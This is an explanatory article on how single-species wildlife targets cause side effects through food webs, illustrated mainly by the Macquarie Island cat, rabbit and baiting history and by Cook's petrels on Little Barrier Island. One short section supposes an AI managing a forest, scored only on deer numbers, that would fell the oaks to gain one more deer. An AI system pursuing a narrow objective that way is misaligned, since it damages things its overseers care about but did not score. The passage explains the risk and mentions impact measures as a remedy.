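# Side effects of managing ecosystems for a single species

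## How can reaching a target for one species harm others?

Conservation agencies, game departments and fisheries often set goals for one species at a time. An agency might want every feral cat off an island, a game department might want more deer for hunters, and a fishery might want the largest catch of cod that the stock can sustain year after year. These are single-species targets, which are management goals for the number, presence, absence or yield of one species. Staff can measure progress toward such targets, and funders can check the results. Many of the targets also do a great deal of good. Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001), in *Viewing Invasive Species Removal in a Whole-Ecosystem Context*, noted that eradicating an invasive species often brings striking benefits to native plants and animals.

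Species eat each other, shelter in each other and compete for the same food, so a large change in one tends to affect others. A side effect is a change in something outside the target, caused by the action taken to reach the target. Some side effects are welcome, but this section covers the harmful ones.

### Four ways a project can go wrong

Stories about wildlife management that "backfired" tend to mix four different outcomes.

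The simplest kind of failure is missing the target. For example, rangers may try to clear an island of rats, but a few survive on a cliff, and two years later the island is full of rats again. The money is gone, but this is a failure to reach the target rather than a side effect of reaching it.

Non-target mortality is the death of other species from the method itself, as when gulls eat bait meant for rats. In fishing, this is called bycatch. Holt and Bonsall (2017), in *Apparent Competition*, liken bycatch to a predator that lives off one prey and kills others incidentally. They see a similar pattern in broad-spectrum pesticides, which farmers spray more as the pest increases, killing more of the other vulnerable species.

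A project can also reach its target without killing anything else and still do damage through an indirect effect, in which one species affects another through at least one further species. For example, after rats are removed, a species whose numbers they had kept low may multiply.

Finally, managers sometimes expect the harm to other species, weigh it and accept it as a trade-off. The physical cause may be the same as in the other cases, such as poison bait or an indirect effect.

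Only unforeseen non-target deaths and unforeseen indirect harm are side effects in the strict sense. A missed target is a failure. If an agency weighed forty dead gulls against the return of a petrel colony, its real goal included gulls, even if its published target names only rats, so the gull deaths are a trade-off. Press reports often call such deaths a side effect because the target is short and public, while the trade-off is recorded in a planning document that few people read. Readers also confuse "unintended" with "unforeseen", and assume that because nobody wanted the gulls to die, nobody expected it. Agencies may be slow to correct this impression because they are blamed less for an accident than for a choice.

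The distinction matters because better forecasting can prevent unexpected harm but can't settle a disagreement about how much gulls matter. One project can cause both expected and unexpected harm. If the agency expected forty dead gulls and found four hundred, forty of the deaths were an accepted tradeoff and the other 360 were a side effect.

### Food webs and the routes through them

A food web is a map of who eats whom in a given place. Ecologists assign each species a trophic level, or position in the web, with plants at the bottom, plant-eaters above them, and predators higher still. In *What is a Trophic Cascade?*, Ripple, Estes and colleagues (2016) call an interaction between two species direct if no other species stands between them, and indirect if one or more do. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Communities are organized into food webs* illustrates indirect effects with the example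 of Macquarie Island, where scientists released a rabbit virus.

Managers who stock a lake with trout also affect its frogs through the trout. *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* describes how stocked game fish harmed the food webs of alpine lakes that naturally had no fish. Plankton, insects and amphibians in these lakes often recovered soon after managers removed the fish.

Indirect harm travels by five main routes, and they overlap.

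A **trophic cascade** is an indirect effect that runs down a food chain, as from predator to herbivore to plants. For example, if farmers shoot the wolves in a valley, the deer multiply and eat the young oaks. The classic real case is the sea otter, which eats the sea urchins that eat kelp. Predators can also start a cascade without killing. Ripple and colleagues cite seagrass that grows better where tiger sharks are present, because dugongs and turtles feed less there. They restrict the term to effects that start with a predator and move downward. If otters increase the kelp and the extra kelp shelters more fish, they call the increase in fish a knock-on effect.

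Ecologists have long disagreed about how much trophic cascades matter. In the 1990s, several argued that cascades occurred mainly in water, because land food webs have so many cross-links that a predator's influence soon dissipates. Dozens of studies have since found cascades on land, including strong ones that begin with wolves. Lane (2017), in *A Review of the Trophic Cascade Concept*, still argues that some ecologists have given the idea an "exaggerated even mythic status", when a cascade is only one path among many in a food web. Cascades on land are well established, but that does not show that a cascade is the most important path in a particular valley.

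Ripple and colleagues also point out that a cascade becomes visible only when someone adds or removes the predator. A removal project may therefore be the first real test of how the local food web works, which partly explains why the results surprise competent people.

**Mesopredator release** is an increase in a mesopredator's numbers or impact after the top predator declines. A mesopredator is a middle-ranking predator that the top predator in a given place kills or suppresses. For example, when gamekeepers trap out the foxes on a moor, stoats can increase and take more plover chicks than before. Ritchie and Johnson (2009) stress in *Predator interactions, mesopredator release and biodiversity conservation* that the labels are relative. A coyote is a mesopredator where wolves live and a top predator where they don't.

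Ritchie and Johnson gathered 61 studies of larger and smaller predators, and more than 95% reported evidence consistent with larger predators suppressing smaller ones or with smaller ones increasing when larger ones declined, which is called mesopredator release. That figure is probably inflated, because "mesopredator release" was one of their search terms and researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish. There were exceptions. Coyotes did not appear to limit raccoons in one study or skunks in another, and the skunks' spray, which works well on large attackers, may help explain the second result. Even where release occurs, its effect may be small. In Sweden, red foxes increased fastest where wolves and lynx had declined fastest, but the productivity of the land had roughly ten times as much influence on fox numbers.

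**Competitor release** occurs when a species increases after people remove another that competed with it. For example, if people poison all the rats on an island, the mice that were competing with them can multiply and eat the island's beetles. A New Zealand study in Ritchie and Johnson's review found that reducing rats did release mice. Ritchie and Johnson list this among interactions between larger and smaller predators. In the field, it can be hard to tell whether a smaller animal increased because it had less competition or because fewer were killed, since a larger animal may both compete with it and kill it.

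**Apparent competition.** One prey species can harm another by supporting a predator of both. A landowner breeds hares for shooting, the hares feed a larger population of foxes, and the foxes wipe out the partridges. From outside this looks like hares and partridges competing for food, hence the name. Holt and Bonsall set out the arithmetic in its simplest form. When prey species *i* is rare, it grows at the rate

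*rᵢ − aᵢP*

where *rᵢ* is its growth rate without predators, *aᵢ* is the rate at which each predator attacks it, and *P* is the density of predators. It can hold on only while *P* stays below *rᵢ/aᵢ*. Give hares a growth rate of 0.9 and an attack rate of 0.01, and they can withstand 90 foxes in the district. Partridges with a growth rate of 0.4 and the same attack rate can withstand only 40. If the hares support 60 foxes, the hares persist and the partridges vanish, with no contact between the two.

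Working out which predator is responsible for a decline can take decades. After people introduced snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, the native arctic hare disappeared from the forest and survived only on the tundra. A biologist proposed in 1967 that the snowshoe hares were food for lynx, which then killed off the arctic hares. Later and more detailed work points mainly to the red fox. The harmed species can also be a predator. *Does the order of invasive species removal matter?* describes how feral pigs attracted golden eagles to California's northern Channel Islands, where the eagles drove three subspecies of island fox close to extinction in the mid-1990s.

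**Loss of food or shelter.** Clearing an invasive shrub can leave the finches that nest in it with nowhere else to go. This is a particular risk when the invader has been present for a long time. Zavaleta and colleagues point out that it may by then have eliminated native species and taken over their roles, so removing it leaves those roles unfilled. They expect unwanted secondary effects to become more likely as the number of interacting invaders rises.

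### The sign rule

Multiplying the signs of the links in a path shows whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. A link is positive if more of the first species means more of the next, and negative if it means less. Lane uses this rule as part of loop analysis, a method that the ecologist Richard Levins developed in the 1970s for webs in which the direction of each effect is known but its size is not.

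Darwin reasoned in 1859 that cats reduce mice (minus), mice reduce bumblebees by raiding their nests (minus), and bumblebees help red clover by pollinating it (plus). Multiplying the three signs gives a plus, so more cats should mean more clover. The same method gives the following results for the invented examples above, with the managers' action as the first link.

| Route | Path | Signs | Last species |
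|---|---|---|---|
| Trophic cascade | managers → wolves → deer → oaks | − × − × − = − | loses |
| Mesopredator release | managers → foxes → stoats → plovers | − × − × − = − | loses |
| Competitor release | managers → rats → mice → beetles | − × − × − = − | loses |
| Apparent competition | managers → hares → foxes → partridges | + × + × − = − | loses |
| Loss of food or shelter | managers → shrub → finches | − × + = − | loses |

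One species' overall effect on another is hard to predict when it has both positive and negative paths. Foxes eat stoats, which helps plovers, but foxes also eat plovers. Counting the paths does not settle whether the overall effect is positive or negative. Lane warns that three positive paths and one negative path do not necessarily add up to a positive effect, because one strong link can outweigh several weak ones.

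Predicting whether trapping foxes will help plovers requires measuring how strongly the species affect one another. *Measures of net effects in signed social and ecological networks* (Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas, 2025) calculates a net effect by multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results across paths. Suppose, on a common scale, that foxes affect plovers directly by −0.3, foxes affect stoats by −0.5, and stoats affect plovers by −0.4. The path through stoats contributes (−0.5) × (−0.4) = +0.2, so the net effect of foxes on plovers is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and trapping foxes helps the plovers slightly. If stoats instead affect plovers by −0.8, every sign in the web stays the same, but the path through stoats contributes +0.4. The net effect of foxes becomes +0.1, and trapping them harms the plovers it was meant to help.

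Ecologists record the direct effect of each species in a web on the growth of every other in a community matrix, *A*. If the effects are expressed without units, *A²* gives those that pass through one intermediate species, *A³* gives those that pass through two, and the net effects are the sum *A + A² + A³ + …*. This sum converges only if effects weaken as they pass through more species. In simulated communities, Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas found a strong correlation between negative net effects and extinction.

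In real webs, each number in the table holds only for particular population sizes and conditions, as Terry, Tabi and colleagues emphasise in *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*. Each is a single value for a relationship that usually changes with abundance. The sign rule is also a simplification. Justus (2006), in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, gives Levins's full version, which also multiplies each path by the feedback among the species outside it. That feedback can cancel the path's effect or reverse its sign.

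Levins designed the method for a press perturbation, a lasting change imposed on one species, such as a permanent cull, rather than a single shock such as a hard frost. But Justus shows that signs alone usually give ambiguous answers, and that the mathematics strictly applies only to vanishingly small changes around a steady state, whereas removing every cat from an island is a very large change. The rule is most useful before an intervention, for identifying which species to monitor and which links to measure.

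### The same structure in AI

AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem with narrow objectives, which are goals that score only some of the things people care about. An AI system rewarded for one quantity has no incentive to protect the others. Suppose such a system manages a forest and is scored on the number of deer. A plan that yields 500 deer and keeps the oaks scores the same as a plan that yields 500 deer and destroys them. If felling the oaks for pasture would bring the count to 501, the system fells them. A human ranger with the same target would probably stop and consult someone, because the ranger cares about oaks whether or not the target includes them. An AI system has that restraint only if its designers or its training supply it, for instance through an impact measure, a formula that penalises the system for how much it changes its surroundings.

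## What happened on Macquarie Island after the cats were removed?

Macquarie Island is a treeless island, 34 km long and up to 5 km wide, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service manages it as a nature reserve, and in 2000 its staff killed the last feral cat there. Over the next six years, rabbits multiplied and stripped the vegetation from many of the coastal slopes, in places down to bare soil. Ecologists have disagreed since 2009 about how far an apparent trophic cascade from cats to rabbits to plants explains the damage.

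### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Sealers discovered the island in 1810 and brought cats within a few years. Rats and mice came ashore by accident, and in 1878 sealing gangs released rabbits for food. By the end of the century, introduced predators had wiped out two land birds found nowhere else, a parakeet and a rail, according to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Book of Hope case study*.

Staff tried poisoning the rabbits in the early 1960s, with little success. In 1966 they released the myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis, but it did not take hold, probably because the island had no insect to carry it. They spent ten years spreading rabbit fleas, then released the virus again in December 1978, and this time it worked. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) estimates that rabbits fell from about 355,000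 in June 1977 to between 20,000 and 30,000 in less than ten years. The virus never became permanently established, so staff had to release it again almost every year.

These totals are based on monthly counts. An observer on high ground scans a two-hectare plot with binoculars for about fifteen minutes, and researchers scale the results up to the whole island. When Terauds and colleagues repeated some counts with a thermal camera, they found more than twice as many rabbits, so they corrected the whole series to match. Older papers use the uncorrected counts, which is largely why they put the 1970s peak at 130,000 or 150,000.

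Cats, meanwhile, were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, mainly burrow-nesting species such as petrels. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*, a press release for a study of the island's rabbits, adds that cats turned to native birds when the virus made rabbits scarce. If so, controlling the rabbits had already caused one side effect, which strengthened the case for removing the cats. But the estimate of 60,000 dates from the early 1970s, before the virus took hold, so the cats were already a serious threat to the birds.

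Staff had been killing cats since 1975 with varying effort. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, reports that a federally funded project began in 1998 and removed the last cat in 2000. Rabbit numbers had started to rise slowly in the mid-to-late 1990s. They rose steeply after 2000 and peaked at about 222,000 in late 2005.

### The argument that cats had controlled the rabbits

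Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. They used the rabbit counts to date the increase in rabbits, vegetation plots to record the damage at particular sites, and satellite images to measure its extent. According to a University of Waikato blog, they found that rabbits had affected 36% of the island's area, and that 17.5% had changed moderately or severely. Short lawns had replaced tall plants in places, and an introduced grass had spread.

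Besides damaging plants, the rabbit boom harmed some of the birds that the cat removal was meant to protect. Rabbits tunnelled into petrel burrows and exposed the birds to skuas, which are large, gull-like native predators. Terauds and colleagues also list effects on the island's stream invertebrates. Rabbits worsened hillside erosion, and the Australian Antarctic Division, which runs the island's research station, reports that one landslide killed hundreds of king penguins.

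Bergstrom and colleagues supported their explanation with statistical models of rabbit numbers and a calculation from the cats' diet. They estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the rabbits on the island when their numbers were low. They concluded that removing the cats had let the rabbits increase even though staff were still releasing the virus. They warned agencies to plan for indirect effects or face large costs later, and put the cost of further work on Macquarie at more than AU$24 million.

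### The argument that the virus had failed

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied within months in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (2009). One of them, Keith Springer, worked for the Parks and Wildlife Service, which had removed the cats, so they were partly defending their own side's work. But their case rests on checkable facts, the most important of which concerns the supply of the virus.

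Between early 1999 and late 2000, staff could get no new stocks of the virus. The laboratory that made it produced a final batch in October 2000, which expired in April 2002. Staff used this batch irregularly, over smaller and smaller areas, until it ran out in 2006. In 2004 many live rabbits had antibodies to myxomatosis, which meant that they had been exposed to the virus and survived. The statistical models in the original study left all this out, because they treated the virus as either present or absent, and as equally effective whenever it was present.

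The rabbits also had plenty to eat, because two decades of low rabbit numbers had let the vegetation recover. Dowding and colleagues thought this food almost certainly helped the population grow so quickly.

The island's history is also evidence against the cats' importance in limiting rabbit numbers. Cats had lived there for about sixty years when rabbits became established, and rabbit numbers reached high peaks around 1950, 1965 and 1977, when nobody was controlling the cats effectively. In 1960, after one of these earlier booms, two botanists predicted that the grassland was "doomed to destruction", but it recovered.

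Dowding and colleagues rejected the diet calculation because it ignored breeding. In the 1970s each breeding female produced an average of 19.3 young in a season, so 2,000 females would produce nearly 40,000. But this doesn't rule out an effect from cats. In a stable population about as many rabbits die each year as are born, so if cats killed 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits a year, they caused between a tenth and a third of some 40,000 deaths. Removing the cats could then let rabbit numbers grow, unless hunger or disease killed the same rabbits instead. The diet figures don't show which would have happened.

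### Telling the two causes apart

Bergstrom and colleagues answered the critics in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* (2009). They argued that rabbits had been able to settle in the 1870s because cats had abundant seabirds to eat. The seabirds later declined, and by 1997 rabbits were the cats' only dominant prey, which would have made cats a greater threat to rabbits than before.

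They also obtained records of how many rabbits staff had infected each year by shooting them with air-gun pellets soaked in virus. These "hits" fell in 2000, but later years were generally within the earlier range or above it. Using the years from 1991 to 2006, they fitted a new model to the island's rabbit counts. With the lower of two sets of population estimates, it gives:

log₁₀(rabbits) = constant + 0.165 × (1 if cats are absent) − 0.00034 × (number of hits)

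The absence of cats is associated with 46% more rabbits (10^0.165 ≈ 1.46), which Bergstrom and colleagues translate into about 20,000 animals. With the higher estimates, the coefficient for cats is 0.248, which corresponds to 77% more rabbits, or about 40,000. The two results differ partly because of how the rabbits were counted. In 2005 staff added seven plots to the original eight, mainly on coastal ground where rabbits had increased most. Excluding the new plots misses many of those rabbits, but including them changes the method just after the cats disappeared.

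Bergstrom and colleagues misleadingly described the effect of the virus in this model as small. The figure of −0.00034 is the effect of a single hit, and their chart of annual hits goes up to 1,600. By the same equation, 485 hits in a year reduce rabbit numbers as much as the presence of cats does, and 1,000 hits cut them by more than half. With the higher population estimates, the effect of the virus was not statistically significant. The re-analysis is good evidence that cats mattered, but it doesn't show that they mattered more than the virus.

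The bigger problem is that the cats and the virus declined at almost the same time. The table shows both alongside the corrected rabbit estimates from Terauds and colleagues.

| Years | Cats | Virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Present | None effective until December 1978 | Peak of about 355,000 |
| 1979–mid-1990s | Present, with some culling | Regular releases | Down to 20,000–30,000 |
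| Late 1990s–2000 | Hunted to zero | Supply irregular from 1999 | Slow rise |
| 2001–2006 | None | Last batch, out of date from 2002 | Peak of about 222,000 |
| 2007–2010 | None | None | Lower, then fairly level at about 136,000 |

Cats alone did not keep rabbits scarce, because rabbits reached their highest recorded number while cats were present and the virus was not. Cats may still have mattered after the virus reduced rabbit numbers. Studies in semi-arid Australia found that predators could hold down a sparse rabbit population but lost control once it became dense. Dowding and colleagues accepted that cats might have done this on Macquarie in the 1980s and 1990s, but said there was no evidence for or against it.

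A rabbit blinded by myxomatosis keeps moving about, which probably makes it easier to catch, so cats may have killed sick rabbits that would otherwise have recovered. In that case, it would make little sense to assign percentages of the blame to the virus and the cats, because those deaths required both.

A clean test would need many years with no cats and a fully effective virus. Macquarie had about two, between the death of the last cat and the expiry of the last batch of virus. Bergstrom and colleagues tried to allow for this by assuming that the expired virus did almost nothing and setting the number of hits to one for every year from 2003. Their model underestimates how much the cats controlled rabbits if the expired virus still worked, and overestimates it if the virus had already weakened before 2003. The years after 2006 don't help much either, because by then the rabbits had probably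 eaten so much vegetation that hunger was limiting them.

Removing the cats probably contributed to the rabbit boom, along with the failing virus and the regrown vegetation, but nobody can now measure how much. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Watching Macquarie Island transform after a massive intervention* names the same three causes. Some of the damage would probably have happened anyway, because the virus would have run out even if the agency had left every cat alive, and the 1977 peak shows that rabbits could overrun the island with cats on it.

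### What the managers expected

The managers' 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that this warning was a single sentence, and that the plan's main concern about rabbits was that hungry cats would eat more seabirds if staff kept suppressing rabbits while cats remained. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since Bergstrom and colleagues also described the rabbit boom as predictable and said only that its extent had not been fully anticipated.

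The managers knew that rabbits might increase and had a safeguard, but they did not foresee that it would fail. It depended on one product that the island's staff could not make, and supply had already become irregular in early 1999, more than a year before the last cat died. Bergstrom and colleagues argued, reasonably, that if the managers had thought cats were important in controlling rabbits, they would have looked harder for other methods as soon as they learned that production was ending, and sought money for them sooner. Full funding for removing the rabbits did not arrive until 2007.

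The two papers disagree less about whether the agency should have removed the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues called the eradication much needed. They suggested that a larger, combined operation might have been cheaper in the long run, but Dowding and colleagues pointed out that nobody then had a method for clearing rabbits and rodents from an island of this size. Springer's figures support this point. Macquarie covers 12,785 hectares, and when planning for the later operation began, the largest island from which anyone had tried to remove ship rats was about 1,000 hectares, and the largest for mice was 800.

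The agency had planned since 1991 to control or eradicate rabbits, rats and mice once suitable methods existed, so the AU$24 million was not simply the price of repairing damage from the cat removal, although readers widely took it that way. Most of the money went on bait, transport and delivery, which Dowding and colleagues argued would have cost about the same with cats still on the island. The cat removal accounts only for the part of the extra ecological damage from the rabbit boom between 2000 and 2011 that the cats would have prevented.

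### Removing the rabbits, rats and mice

In 2001 a New Zealand team cleared rats from Campbell Island, which many had considered too large and remote for an eradication. Encouraged by this, the Parks and Wildlife Service began planning in 2004 to remove rabbits, ship rats and house mice from Macquarie together. Helicopters would drop cereal pellets containing brodifacoum, a rodent poison that also kills rabbits, and hunters with dogs would find any surviving rabbits. The agency chose winter for the drops because most seabirds and seals would be away.

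Some scavenging birds stay all year, and brodifacoum remains toxic inside a dead animal. A gull can die from eating a pellet or a poisoned rabbit, and a skua can then die from eating the gull. The planners knew this and judged the risk to bird populations acceptably low.

Baiting began in June 2010, and the weather was so bad that the team gave up after covering about 8% of the island. Over the next six months staff found 960 dead birds: 385 kelp gulls, 323 giant petrels, 230 skuas and 22 ducks. The seabird biologist Rachael Alderman wrote in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* that the number of deaths was substantially higher than many people had anticipated.

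The federal government ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do the island more harm than finishing it. *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (Springer and Carmichael 2012) describes two changes the team then made. In February 2011 staff spread grated carrot laced with rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which infects only rabbits. The virus killed 80–90% of the rabbits before the next bait drop, so scavengers would find far fewer poisoned carcasses. The team also sent out more people to collect dead animals, although Springer later judged that this achieved little because birds had already fed on most of the carcasses.

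By July 2011 helicopters had spread bait over the whole island twice. Searchers found 1,464 dead birds that year, or 0.11 per hectare baited, compared with roughly 0.93 the year before. They searched harder in 2011, so the death rate probably fell by more than the carcass counts show. Alderman estimated that at least 2,500 birds died over the two years, because some carcasses disappeared and some birds died at sea.

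About 760 of the dead birds were giant petrels, which Australia lists as threatened. Most of those tested were northern giant petrels, and 80% of all the giant petrels found were male. Losing so many males does extra harm because these birds form long-term pairs and a chick needs both parents. The number of northern giant petrels breeding on the island fell by about 30%. Southern giant petrels declined by a similar amount even though staff found very few of them dead, and Alderman thought the missing birds had probably died at sea. Staff detected that loss because they had been counting breeding pairs since 1994; a carcass count would have missed almost all of it.

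The agency declared the island free of all three species in 2014, after hunters and dogs had found only 13 more rabbits, including a litter of four, and search teams had covered more than 92,000 km. The operation cost about A$20 million, less than the A$24.7 million budget.

### Skuas lose their prey

The poison and the loss of the rabbits both harmed the brown skua, a native predator. The introduced rabbits had been a major part of its diet for over a century, and some skuas hunted them in pairs, one flushing young rabbits from a burrow while the other waited.

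A 2021 factsheet from the Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian government research programme, describes how Toby Travers of the University of Tasmania and colleagues measured the effect. They counted nests and surviving chicks over ten years, and compared the chemistry of feathers from before and after the eradication to learn what the birds had eaten. Nest density fell from 7.14 per square kilometre before the eradication to 3.73 in the first three years after it, then rose to 4.46 over the following four. The average number of chicks raised fell from one per nest to fewer than one for every two nests, and did not recover during the study.

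To separate the effects of lost prey and poisoning, the researchers modelled how far the number of skua nests would have fallen from the loss of rabbits alone and compared that with the actual decline. Lost prey accounted for the decline in three of the four areas they studied, but on the west coast poisoning accounted for up to 95% of it. Poison killed at least 500 skuas across the island. This comparison used four areas with different local conditions, unlike the argument about cats and the myxoma virus, but it depends on the model of prey loss being right.

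Managers had expected some decline in skuas but had not estimated its size. Many assumed that rabbits had raised skua numbers above their natural level, so a fall would return them to normal. Mary-Anne Lea, who worked on the study, offered another view in *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*, published by the university's marine institute, IMAS. Introduced animals had destroyed the petrels that skuas once ate, so rabbits may have replaced the lost food and kept skua numbers where they had been. If Lea is right, the food shortage should ease as petrels return. Nobody has a count of skuas from before the sealers arrived, which could show which view is correct.

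Nearly all the skuas now feed mainly on penguins, and those nesting near penguin colonies have done best. The researchers did not expect this to harm the penguins, which far outnumber the skuas.

### The birds and plants that came back

The agency met its target for cats, and removing them achieved its purpose, which was to stop burrowing petrels from dying out on the island. Grey petrels bred there in 2000 for the first time in more than 80 years.

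*Patterns of recovery in extant and extirpated seabirds* (Bird, Fuller and Shaw, 2024) compared surveys from the 1970s with surveys from 2017 and 2018, and used regular monitoring from the years between. Since the cats were removed, blue petrels have increased by 14% a year and grey petrels by 10%. Antarctic prions and white-headed petrels, which had survived on the main island alongside the cats, increased by only about 1% a year.

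The fast growth starts from very small numbers. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *The recovery of burrowing petrels on Macquarie Island following invasive predator control* estimates 5,500 breeding pairs of blue petrels and 250 of grey petrels, compared with 160,000 pairs of prions. At those growth rates, the prions add about 1,600 pairs a year and the grey petrels about 25. Birds arriving from elsewhere account for much of the growth in the two returning species. Rats were still eating petrels until 2011, so the cat removal doesn't explain the whole increase. But grey petrels came back while rats, mice and a growing number of rabbits were still there, so the start of the recovery can be credited to the cat removal.

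Northern giant petrels have returned to the breeding numbers they had before the baiting, so their 30% loss is one of the few side effects on the island known to have fully reversed. Albatrosses, which nest in the shelter of plants on the slopes, may also be benefiting. Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues (2020) reported early signs of better breeding after the rabbits were removed, in *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*.

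The vegetation recovered quickly. Photographs in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Vegetation recovery on Macquarie Island* show lush tussock grass on ground that rabbits had eaten down to apparently dead roots ten years earlier. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature rated the island's outlook as "good". Its assessment, *Macquarie Island* (2025), describes most of the vegetation as in its best condition for over a century. This supports Dowding and colleagues' claim that the plants would recover, though they recovered because the agency spent another A$20 million removing the rabbits.

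Cushion plants on the high ground are a serious exception. Up to 90% have died in the worst places, which IUCN attributes to a changing climate and a disease rather than to rabbits. Two introduced birds, the redpoll and the starling, still breed on the island. A food-web model predicted that both would increase once the rabbits and rodents were gone. That could affect insects and the spread of seeds, but nobody monitors either bird.

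The skuas' change of diet may also affect the spread of disease. IUCN warns that skuas ranging more widely for food could carry infections between penguin colonies. In August 2026 the Australian government said it would withdraw all 24 people from the research station because it expected H5 bird flu to arrive during the spring breeding season (News Wire, *Australia pulls its team off Macquarie Island*, 2026). The virus had not reached the island then.

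## When cats are removed from an island, can rats do more harm than the cats did?

On Macquarie Island, rabbits multiplied after the cats had gone. Rats threaten birds more directly than rabbits do, because they eat eggs and chicks. Introduced cats and rats live together on at least 80 islands (Fan, Kuang and Feng, 2005, *Cats protecting birds revisited*). Agencies have usually dealt with the cats first because cats do the most obvious damage. If the cats had been keeping rat numbers down, removing them first could leave the birds worse off.

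### When the birds gain

The sum is the same as for the foxes, stoats and plovers. Let *b* be how strongly cats reduce birds directly, *c* how strongly cats reduce rats, and *a* how strongly rats reduce birds. Removing the cats helps the birds by *b* but costs them *a* × *c* through the extra rats, so they gain only if

*b > ac*

If *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, the birds gain 0.1 when *c* is 0.4, break even when it is 0.6, and lose 0.1 when it is 0.8. Cats kill the same number of birds when *c* is 0.4 as when it is 0.8, so an agency has to know how the cats affect the rats as well as how many birds they kill.

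Cats sometimes do very little to limit rats. On Terceira in the Azores, *Nest predation of Cory's shearwater Calonectrisborealis (Aves, Procellariiformes) by introduced mammals* found no apparent relation between the abundance of cats and black rats, and concluded that removing the cats would help the birds without affecting the rats. That would make *c* roughly zero. The evidence is indirect, though. Places with plenty of food may support more of both, which could hide any effect of one on the other.

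### The cat, rat and bird models

The simple condition treats the three strengths as fixed, but they change as the populations change. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*, built the first model to follow all three populations over time. With the symbols simplified, their equation for the number of birds, *B*, is:

*dB/dt = gB(1 − B/K) − eR × B/(B + S) − mC × B/(B + R)*

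The first term is the growth of the bird population, at a rate *g*, up to the number *K* the island can support. The second is the loss to *R* rats, each of which would eat *e* birds a year if it ate nothing else. Each rat takes fewer birds when there is more of its other food, *S*, such as seeds and insects. The third is the loss to *C* cats, which catch birds and rats in proportion to their numbers. With 1,000 birds and 3,000 rats, birds make up a quarter of what a cat catches.

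Rats therefore affect the birds in three ways: they eat birds, distract cats from hunting them, and feed a larger population of cats. Similar equations describe the rat and cat populations, each limited by its food supply.

Either predator alone can wipe out the birds in this model. With both present, all three species may persist, or the birds may die out while the predators survive. In some cases the cats eliminate the rats and so save birds that the rats would have wiped out. Courchamp and colleagues advised agencies to study the rats before removing the cats, and suggested that a controlled population of cats might be better for the birds than none, at least for a time.

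Fan and colleagues found this plausible but thought the equations were badly built. If the birds disappear, for example, each cat goes on killing the same number of rats a year however few are left. The model also ignores the time that predators lose by getting in each other's way. Fan and colleagues started again from how a cat spends its time, which they divided into searching, handling birds, handling rats and dealing with other cats. The number of birds that one cat catches per unit of time is then

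*αB / (1 + αtB + βuR + w(C − 1))*

where *α* and *β* are how efficiently it finds birds and rats, *t* and *u* are the times needed to handle one of each, and *w* measures the time wasted on other cats. The catch now levels off. Leave out the rats and the other cats, and let *α* be 0.01 and *t* one hour. A cat among 100 birds catches one every two hours. With 1,000 birds it catches 0.91 an hour, less than twice as many from ten times the prey.

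Fan and colleagues still found a danger to the birds when they used the better equations. They distinguished a mild release, in which the extra rats harm the birds without eliminating them, from a severe one, in which the rats drive the birds extinct, and they derived a mathematical condition sufficient for the severe kind. They had weaker evidence that this happens outside a model. They note that people on Amsterdam Island in the Indian Ocean abandoned an attempt to reduce the cats after rats and mice allegedly increased.

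### Little Barrier Island

The best-known field evidence comes from Little Barrier Island, or Hauturu, a nature reserve off northern New Zealand. It holds by far the largest colony of Cook's petrel, a burrowing seabird that weighs about 190 grams and lays one egg a season. Pacific rats had lived there for centuries when settlers brought cats. Wildlife staff killed the last cat in 1980, and the Department of Conservation poisoned the rats in 2004.

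Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland and colleagues used the two eradications as a natural experiment, which they published in 2007. They monitored burrows from 2004 to 2007 and compared them with records going back to the early 1970s. The NZ Herald reported the share of burrows that produced a chick able to leave the nest:

| Predators on the island | Chicks per burrow |
|---|---|
| Cats and rats | 0.32 |
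| Rats only | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.59 |

After the cats had gone, nest failures rose from 68% to 91%, an increase of about a third, and the number of successful nests fell to less than a third of what it had been. Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* wrongly reported that three times as many chicks died. The study counted chicks that left their burrows, but the article described them as having reached adulthood. After leaving the burrow, the petrels spend several years mostly at sea before they breed.

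Most of the earlier data came from Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, which describes how rats killed eggs and chicks. In 1971 the researchers dug observation shafts into burrows at about 700 metres so that they could check the nests, and covered the shafts with flat rocks. The parents take turns sitting on the egg, each for two weeks at a time while the other feeds at sea. If the sitting bird runs short of energy before its mate returns, it leaves the egg. Rats ate every unattended egg the researchers recorded, including one left for less than an hour and a half. Parents guard a newly hatched chick for only a day or two, and rats could kill chicks up to 50 days old.

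Breeding success averaged 33% over seven seasons between 1971 and 1982, and less than 13% over five seasons between 1984 and 2003. Imber and colleagues estimated that in two of the last seasons rats destroyed the eggs or chicks of 70–90% of the pairs that would otherwise have succeeded.

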